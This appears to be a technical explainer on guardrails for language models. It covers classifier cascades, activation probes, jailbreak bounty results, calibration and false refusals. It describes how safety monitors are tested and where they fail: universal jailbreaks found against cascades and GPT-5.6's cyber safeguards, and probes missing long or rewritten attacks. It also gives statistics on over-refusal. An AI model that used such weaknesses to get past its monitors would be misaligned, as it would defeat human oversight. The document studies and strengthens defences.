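Anthropic's 2025 design used one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. It needs that context because some answers look harmless without the question, as in the tiger example. This change increased the cost, which Anthropic later reduced.

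The exchange classifier would be very slow if it reprocessed the whole conversation for each batch, so it uses prompt caching, which stores the computations for text it has already processed. It also needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifier, fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well when the developers gave it the answer too.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the old pair because it used a Haiku-sized model to read the answers, where the old pair had used a smaller one. The two-stage cascade, made of two exchange classifiers, cut the cost to 27.8% of the old pair's.

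Only part of this saving came from the cascade, because Anthropic also moved to newer models and improved the software that runs them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated second-stage classifier alone cost a third as much as the old exchange classifier, or about 50 on this scale. The cascade formula then predicts 0.433 × 50 = 22 for the complete system, below the reported 27.8. A second-stage cost of about 64 would fit better. With either figure, upgrading the model saved at least as much as adding the cascade, so an operator with an old guard model should probably look for a newer, more efficient one before building a second stage.

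### Reading the protected model's activations

As it processes each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. A probe reuses these activations, so it doesn't have to process the text again. Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations from all layers at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A standard function converts z into a probability of harm, and z = 0 gives 50%.

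For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, running the probe takes about 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. A probe therefore adds almost no computation. It was harder to train one that could judge an answer while the model was still writing it, and Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual method to do so.

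One change was to smooth the scores. A single unusual token can produce a high score, and in a streamed answer one false alarm is enough to stop the text. During training, the developers therefore replaced each score with the average of the last 16:

s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the unsmoothed probe gives a probability of harm of nearly 100% at that one token. The smoothed score is (8 − 30) / 16 = −1.4, or a probability of about 20%. In use, the probe keeps a running average in which older scores gradually lose weight, because this requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

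The other change concerns the labels. Anthropic's training data says whether a whole exchange is harmful but not where the harm begins. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless paragraph and then diverge. If every token counts equally, the probe learns from one exchange that the paragraph is harmful and from the other that it is harmless, so it settles near 50%. The developers therefore gave each token a weight that depends on its smoothed score:

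weight(t) = exp(s(t) / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all tokens in the exchange

total loss = sum over all tokens of weight(t) × loss(t)

The loss at a token measures how far the probe's prediction there is from the exchange's label. The constant τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. If a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2 at three positions, the weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for treating the first two as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm, the error that would cut off a good answer.

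The 2025 classifiers dealt with the same labelling problem by using the highest score so far. Cunningham and colleagues also tried this for the probe, but it worked less well than the softmax weighting above. With the maximum, only the highest-scoring token affects each training step, which can make training unstable or slow. Softmax weighting still favours high scores but lets the other tokens contribute a little.

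In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used for training, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it used all layers, and more when it used fewer. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An average over general conversations could hide this difference, which matters for an operator with many researchers among its users.

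### The final system

The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, even though all of them learned from the same data. Together, the probe and the second-stage classifier let through fewer attacks than either alone. They also beat the two separate classifiers combined, which cost more to run.

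The developers chose the mix for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which slightly favours every combination. But for the probe and the second-stage classifier, equal weights did nearly as well as the best mix, so that pair's advantage doesn't depend on careful tuning.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

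final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0, the cascade would block this exchange, which the second-stage classifier would have passed on its own.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which it gave verdicts but did not act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. If we count the probe's computation as zero and the second stage's as 64, as estimated above, the cascade formula gives 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, which matches the relative computation Anthropic reports. If the old pair in this comparison added about as much computation as the 2025 system did (23.7%), the new system adds less than 1%.

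### What the comparison can show

Anthropic paid outside testers for successful attacks on four systems. Each tester tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability, called a serious failure below, if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Protected model | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures / attempts | Failures per million attempts (95% interval) |
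|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

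Cunningham and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, so the table uses exact Poisson intervals, which are standard for counts of rare events. They show that the counts barely distinguish the three later systems. The final system's true failure rate could be three times the cascade's measured rate, or a small fraction of it.

Even the gap between the oldest system and the newest could be due to chance. If the two were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence that exchange classifiers helped is stronger. The three systems that use them had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 4% to 5% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person may submit thousands of variations on a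 single idea, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The tests also differed in ways that the intervals don't reflect. The systems protected three different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much between the first two, because the 2025 work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. It also stopped charging attempts against the testers' credits. Better information and larger rewards should make failures more common, but free attempts may encourage casual ones, which would lower the failure rate per attempt.

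Comparing the systems by how long testers took to find failures is no more conclusive. The one serious failure in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, while those in the cascade took an average of 33 hours. Testers took 100 hours to find the one attack on the exchange classifier that worked on all eight questions, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the old pair. The testers reported these times themselves.

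No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the cascade or the final system. But experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. When paid volunteers fail to find such attacks, that is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

The difference in cost is much clearer. A fall from 150 to 3.5 is too large to be due to sampling chance, though newer models may account for some of it.

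The final system refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the old pair in this comparison. Anthropic contrasts the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the reduction look larger. The final system also refused 120 to 140 more requests per million than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. Some of the refused requests in all these figures were presumably harmful.

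### Escalating by topic

OpenAI also uses a two-stage monitor, but its first stage checks for a topic instead of an attack. In GPT-5, according to the system card that Cunningham and colleagues quote, a fast classifier checked only whether content was related to biology. The GPT-5.6 version covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On-topic content goes to a second model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the response under a category in OpenAI's list of threats, if any applies, and blocks high-risk responses.

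A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful intention, and the reasoner still checks plain-looking questions about dangerous pathogens. But it also checks harmless questions about biology, so the share p in the cost formula depends on what users talk about. If 2% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns biology, the reasoner runs on 2% of it. A company that sells software to biology laboratories might escalate 90%, and then the first stage saves money only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the reasoner. Such a company would do better with a first stage like Anthropic's, which escalates by suspicion.

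The first stage limits recall here too, because the reasoner never receives harmful content that the first stage classifies as off topic. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs two kinds of topic classifier, one of which reads activations, and escalates content when any of them flags it. This raises the first stage's recall but also increases the number of escalations.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the complete monitor had these recall figures:

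| Domain | Prompt | Generated answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts an example as caught when either check flags it, the two checks complement each other in biology, where overall recall is five points higher than the answer check's. In cybersecurity it is less than one point higher, so the prompt check catches almost nothing that the answer check misses. The prompt check may still save money by stopping some requests before the model writes an answer. OpenAI doesn't publish false-positive rates with these figures, so readers can't tell from them how much harmless work the monitor interrupts.

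A fixed test set is also weak evidence of how a monitor will perform against people who adapt to it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and see the classifiers' labels, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. These results can't be used to rank OpenAI's design against Anthropic's, because the domains and the testers' access differed.

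Some monitors have to check a large share of the traffic. For Astra, OpenAI added a check for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself and applied it to all external use that involves tools. OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant.

### Probes for very long prompts

Anthropic truncated its 7,000 test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, but users of some models submit far more, for example when they paste in an entire codebase. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts can fail badly on such long inputs. They studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and looked only at what users send to the model, not its answers.

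A simple probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 6 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.75 in a 200-token prompt, so the probe flags it, but −0.9996 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax. It computes several sets of token scores, takes the maximum of each and adds them together. But a long prompt also gives a harmless text many more chances to produce one high score. Their selected design avoids both errors by taking a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and then the highest of those averages. The table shows a selection of their results:

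| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| One MultiMax probe | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

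The last row shows results for a general language model prompted to detect attacks. The selected probe matches it on short attacks and does better on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but the probe misses almost twice as many attacks that develop over several messages. On another set of attacks, which a language model had rewritten to escape detection, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

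Kramár and colleagues combine the results of all their tests into one error score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scores 2.64% and Flash scores 2.04%. They claim that another of their probes outperforms every language model they tried, but in their table it scores 2.50%, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is safer to conclude that the probes are nearly as good and far cheaper, and this holds only for an operator who cares as much about false alarms as Google does.

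Training a probe on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. An automated search generated about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the best ones are kept. The best design had an error of 2.53% without training on long prompts. These differences are small, and the tests could not distinguish the best probes from one another.

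### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, but differently from Anthropic. Their cascade has a lower and an upper threshold. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the language model. Its recall is therefore:

recall = share of attacks above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × recall of the language model on those

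Suppose the probe scores 1,000 attacks and puts 300 above the upper threshold, 650 between the two thresholds and 50 below the lower one. If the language model catches 90% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches 300 + 585 = 885. If the language model had to confirm every suspicious prompt and caught 90% of all 950, the total would be 855. The cascade catches 30 more attacks, but every false alarm above the upper threshold stands because the language model doesn't check those prompts. The cost hardly changes, because attacks are such a small part of normal traffic.

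A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is far more certain than the gain in accuracy. Sending Flash more prompts beyond the best point made the results worse, because its wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

Google has since put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

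### What other operators can copy

A company that reaches its protected model through an outside service usually can't read the model's activations, so it can't add its own probe. It can still build a cascade in which a small encoder escalates some items to a larger guard. With an encoder like the one da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained for ordinary processors, only the escalated items would need a graphics processor.

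A company that runs an open model itself can train a probe, but it has to plan to retrain the probe when it switches models. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. A guardrail model that reads text can stay in place after the switch.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a quarter of their training data was enough for the probe. They also advise recomputing the activations during training instead of storing them, because moving such large files took longer. For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues instead loaded all the activations into memory once, which they found simpler. Either method should work for a small dataset of short prompts.

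The operator of a cascade also needs a way to find the harmful items that the first stage misses, because normal operation doesn't reveal them. The operator can send a random 1% of the passed items to the second stage, which adds at most 0.01 × c₂ to the cost per item. Harmful items are rare in ordinary traffic, so a small sample may contain none, and the operator should also send known attacks through the complete system. This also tests the surrounding software, where Anthropic again found faults that let attacks through.

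## Setting thresholds and limiting false refusals

Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail model with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 95 of those 100, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Its precision is 95 / 1,095, or just under 9%, so about 91% of its flags are false.

Catching the last five harmful exchanges would raise precision only to 9.1%. To make half the flags correct, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to about 0.01%. On a test set that was half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

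### How false flags add up

False flags add up over a long session as well as across several classifiers. If each check has a false-positive rate f and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one false flag in n checks is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

False positives add up across classifiers and across the exchanges in a session. If errors are independent, five classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless exchanges will together flag 1 − 0.995⁵ = 2.5% of them. Under the same assumption, a single classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% will interrupt 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of harmless sessions that last 50 exchanges. At a rate of 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest cascade refused, it would interrupt about 2.5% of those sessions.

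In practice, the mistakes are related because the same prompts set off different safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested this on harmless prompts, counting a false refusal whenever the user got no answer. One safeguard, an instruction that primes the protected model to refuse, by itself caused refusals on 86% of 400 harmless but alarming prompts. Six safeguards together, including this one, refused 88%, so the other five added about two percentage points.

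Errors also cluster on particular users. Suppose the average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but every false flag falls on the 1% of users who work in a sensitive field, giving each of them a rate of 10%. In a session of 50 exchanges, such a user almost certainly gets at least one false flag and gets about five on average. The classifier now interrupts about 1% of sessions, compared with 4.9% when errors are spread evenly, but the people affected can hardly use the product. An operator who monitors only the average can't tell these two cases apart.

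False refusals can also cluster by language. In its developers' tests, the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, against 16.2% in a mostly European group. The larger model flagged 60.7% and 52.6% in the two Asian groups. The developers blame thin training data, partly because these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples. Their own figures contradict this, since Chinese, Japanese and Korean have an even smaller share, yet the smaller model flagged only 22.5% of harmless prompts in those languages.

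### A threshold for each kind of harm

An operator can derive a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_false the cost of flagging a harmless item, and C_miss the cost of passing a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Passing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

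flag if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Here are two categories with invented costs:

| Category | Cost of a false refusal | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical weapons | 1 | 999 | 0.001 |
| Profanity | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

If a request has a 3% chance of being harmful, the operator should flag it when the possible harm is a chemical weapon but pass it when the harm is profanity. A single threshold of 0.5 would pass the weapons request and block some mild swearing that the operator would rather allow.

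A false flag also does much more harm when it leaves a distressed person without an answer than when it only triggers the second stage of a cascade.

### Whether the scores are probabilities

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 really are harmful. A classifier that is calibrated on a benchmark will be overconfident about harm on real traffic, where harm is rarer. If harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same in both places, the operator can correct for this using odds, which are p / (1 − p):

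odds in traffic = odds from the score × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in the test)

The odds of harm are 1 on a test that is half harmful, but about 0.0001 in the traffic described at the start of this section. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 on the test, which fall to about 0.0099 in that traffic. The item then has only about a 1% chance of being harmful, which is still high enough to flag it under the chemical-weapons threshold.

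Many guardrail models are poorly calibrated even on benchmarks. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on twelve public datasets. They sorted each model's verdicts into bins by confidence and compared that confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

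Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts. In 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 51 (85%) are correct. In the other 40, its average confidence is 70% and 28 (70%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

Every guard's average error was above 10%, a level usually considered poor, and the guards were mostly overconfident. The error also varied by dataset. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. On answers to jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 3's error ranged from 17.1% to 36.5% depending on which model wrote them, so an operator who replaces the protected model should recheck the thresholds.

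A guardrail model can detect threats well and still be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. It gave too few wrong verdicts for overconfidence to explain most of that error, so it must often have been underconfident.

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 pulls the result towards 50%. Contextual calibration gives the model a blank input, measures which way it leans, and corrects for that. These are some of the average errors:

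| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, answers | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| MD-Judge, answers | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

They chose the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, so an operator who fits it to their own labelled traffic may do better. Temperature scaling can make a threshold mean what the formula assumes, but because it doesn't change how items are ranked, it can't reduce false refusals without letting more harmful content through.

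The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But even a low calibration error would be weak support for a threshold of 0.001, because the error is computed over wide bins. Items with a 0.1% and a 3% chance of harm will usually fall into the same bin, yet the formula treats them differently.

An operator can avoid probabilities altogether by counting mistakes at each candidate threshold. Suppose the classifier from the first example could also run at a higher threshold, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Per million exchanges, the results would be:

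| Threshold | Harmful exchanges missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5 | 1,000 |
| Higher | 20 | 100 |

The lower threshold prevents 15 misses and adds 900 false flags, so it is better if one miss does more harm than 60 false flags. This method needs scores that rank items well and enough labelled examples to estimate the miss rate and the false-flag rate. HaloGuard's developers also set thresholds on held-out data, with a separate one for each of the model's 75 output labels.

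### What causes false refusals

A low threshold for a severe risk will catch many harmless requests that resemble it. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) attribute false refusals in chat models to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words regardless of context. When they asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the request was harmful and illegal.

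Guardrail models can have the same weakness. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a blank prompt, it assigned a 90.5% probability to "safe". That probability fell to 53.1% when the prompt was the single word "unsafe".

An alarming prompt can also make a guard model more likely to judge a harmless answer as harmful. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot answers with a blank space and had Llama Guard 3 judge them. The average probability it gave to "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. Since a blank answer is harmless, a guard with this tendency is also likely to block good refusals of unsafe prompts.

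People in some professions need the same information as the people an operator wants to stop. A shopkeeper may ask how shoplifters work, and a fire investigator may ask about accelerants and ignition points, as an arsonist might. Training the classifier better helps when the wording reveals the user's purpose. Otherwise the request is ambiguous, and the operator needs more information about the user or the context to judge it.

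Gaps in training data cause other false refusals. HaloGuard's developers first translated only their harmful prompts into other languages. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Synthetic data can create the same problem in English if a word such as "malware" appears only in harmful examples, because the model may then flag defensive security work. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones (near-misses) make up 48% of HaloGuard's final dataset, and ordinary harmless requests make up another 17%.

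### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech such as killing time, violent verbs with harmless targets such as weeds, and questions about video games, history or fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions with small changes, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. They are included because a model that allowed everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts.

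Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, which keeps them clear but limits their number. Developers now also train on them. HaloGuard's training sources include about 21,000 records labelled as XSTest material, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence that HaloGuard avoids false refusals.

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, generated it in three steps:

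1. A lightly restricted language model wrote 2,000 harmful prompts per category.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five prompts that should sound alarming but be safe to answer.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they rejected it, an unmoderated model answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the answer was safe.

The benchmark also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

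Some of the prompts labelled harmless are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% could still be harmful after the vote, or roughly 1,400 of the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard subset contains. These errors could be concentrated in the hard subset, because it consists of prompts that several models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. A guard that flags a few percent of the hard subset may therefore be right about some of those prompts.

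Recently reported false-positive rates vary widely. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a reasoning guard called Arbiter flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a guard that skips the written reasoning. *PGuard* (2026) reports average rates across XSTest and OR-Bench of 6.1% for the best version of its guard and 17.4% and 22.4% for two competitors.

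Results for what appears to be the same guard can differ as much. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, far below the 12.6% that Mozilla.ai reports for its Llama Guard wrapper. The tests may have used different versions of the model or different parts of the benchmark. Two other guards in *HE-Guardrail* flagged almost no harmless prompts, but they also stopped fewer attacks, so a low false refusal rate means little without the corresponding recall. In *TRACE* (2026), by contrast, the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 blocked safe content far more often than they missed harmful content.

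These benchmarks use deliberately difficult prompts, so their rates don't predict false refusals on ordinary traffic. False refusals can be common there too. Different versions of PGuard flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic. Even at 3.7%, if errors were independent, a guard would interrupt about 85% of harmless 50-query sessions at least once.

### Measured remedies

One of the easiest ways to reduce false refusals is to remove a blanket instruction to be cautious. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts but about 55 points more of the harmless ones. These are old models, but the refusal-priming instruction in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* was also the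 largest source of false refusals. An operator who adds a dedicated classifier should test whether such an instruction still blocks enough additional harmful prompts to justify the false refusals.

Adding near-miss examples to the training data addresses a likely cause of false refusals, but its separate effect is unknown because HaloGuard's developers didn't test a version without them. When they reviewed the model's remaining errors, they found that most false alarms were real mistakes and only 3% came from wrong labels. It is also unclear whether a larger model helps, because their report gives the larger version's false-positive rate as 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another, compared with 4.3% for the smaller version.

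Taking earlier text into account helps when checking streamed answers. Both versions of PGuard that do this flagged fewer harmless answers than a version that doesn't.

### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

An input check can block a request that the protected model would have handled safely. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) proposes OutGuard, which checks the answer instead and is designed for models that accept images as well as text. During training, ordinary answers, refusals and answers that warn the user count as safe, even if the prompt was harmful, and only answers that provide harmful content count as unsafe.

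OutGuard trains a small classifier for each layer of the protected model. Each classifier weights the hidden states at the answer's tokens, so that a few harmful words can count for more than a long harmless introduction, and then classifies their weighted sum. Li and Zhan keep only the classifiers that do well on validation data and take a majority vote among them.

They compared OutGuard with LoD, an existing guard that also reads hidden states, and with a version of LoD that they retrained on OutGuard's data and labels:

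| Protected model | Guard | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | LoD, retrained | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | LoD | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | LoD, retrained | 0.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | OutGuard | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Retraining accounted for most of the reduction in blocked answers, and OutGuard's design for a smaller part. An operator could therefore try relabelling an existing classifier's training data before building a new classifier. On Qwen 3.5, the retrained LoD missed fewer harmful answers than OutGuard, although Li and Zhan write that OutGuard beats it on every measure.

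The table probably exaggerates the benefit to users, because the "safe answers" include the model's refusals of harmful prompts, and blocking one of those only replaces one refusal with another. XSTest's safe prompts are a better test, and Li and Zhan ran them with generated images added. OutGuard blocked 58.4% of them with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen. That was better than the other guards, which blocked 70.8% to 100%, but a product that turned away most of these harmless requests would still be very frustrating to use.

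The OutGuard classifiers Li and Zhan describe read hidden states from the answer's own tokens, so the model has to generate those tokens first. This contradicts their claim that OutGuard decides before the model has produced its answer. An operator should therefore expect to hold the text back, as with any other output check, and then wait about 0.2 seconds for the verdict.

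## Deciding what happens after a flag

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot why snake venom can make blood pressure drop sharply, and the guardrail model flags the question as help with a toxin. The flag is a mistake. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The harm to the student depends on what the application does after the flag.

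### Six possible responses

| Response | What a false flag costs the user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The whole answer | That this wording triggered a flag, and which category if the refusal names it |
| Stop the answer partway | The rest of the answer, and sometimes a charge for the first part | Roughly which passage triggered the flag, plus the text before it |
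| Answer in general terms | Details that the user may need | Where the limit lies, if the answer mentions one |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Some quality, and often some time | That the request triggered a flag, if the application announces the switch |
| Log the exchange for human review | Privacy | Nothing at the time |
| Restrict the account | The whole service | That the account has drawn attention, but not which message did it |

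A refusal is more useful to an honest user when it includes a reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that its classifiers usually return a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", with each refusal. A developer could use the category to tell the user that a biology rule caused the refusal, but an attacker could also use it to learn which classifier to evade.

Charging for refusals makes repeated attempts more expensive. In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for a refusal that came before any output, or count it towards the customer's usage limits. It now counts all such refusals and charges for them in three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. At $10 per million input tokens, a 400-token request costs 0.4 cents, so a thousand failed attempts cost about $4. That won't stop a determined person, but it adds up for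 very large operations. Honest users also pay when the classifier flags them by mistake, so Anthropic charges only in categories where it finds few such mistakes.

Stopping an answer partway can cause problems later in the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished answer, and in 2025 it warned that the conversation would keep producing refusals until the developer removed or rewrote the turn that caused the first one.

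Falling back to a weaker model works only if that model can't help cause the harm. This is most plausible for biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. Falling back doesn't work for a fake bank message, because a much weaker model can write a convincing one.

Human review doesn't interrupt anyone, but it is slow. Reviewing the roughly 1,095 flags per million exchanges in the threshold example would take about 55 hours at three minutes per flag. By then, a person who needed only one dangerous answer would already have it. Review is better at catching patterns, such as an account that writes hundreds of bank messages.

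Restricting accounts automatically is risky because false flags cluster on particular users, so a person should look at the exchanges first. Suppose an operator suspends accounts after five flags in a session. The specialist described earlier, who averages five false flags per session, would be suspended in 57% of sessions if the mistakes were otherwise independent.

### How Claude Fable 5 used fallback

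The fullest public example of fallback is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two versions with the same capabilities. Fable 5 had classifiers and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had none and was open only to approved organisations.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that when the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (here, training another model on Claude's outputs), the system passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback.

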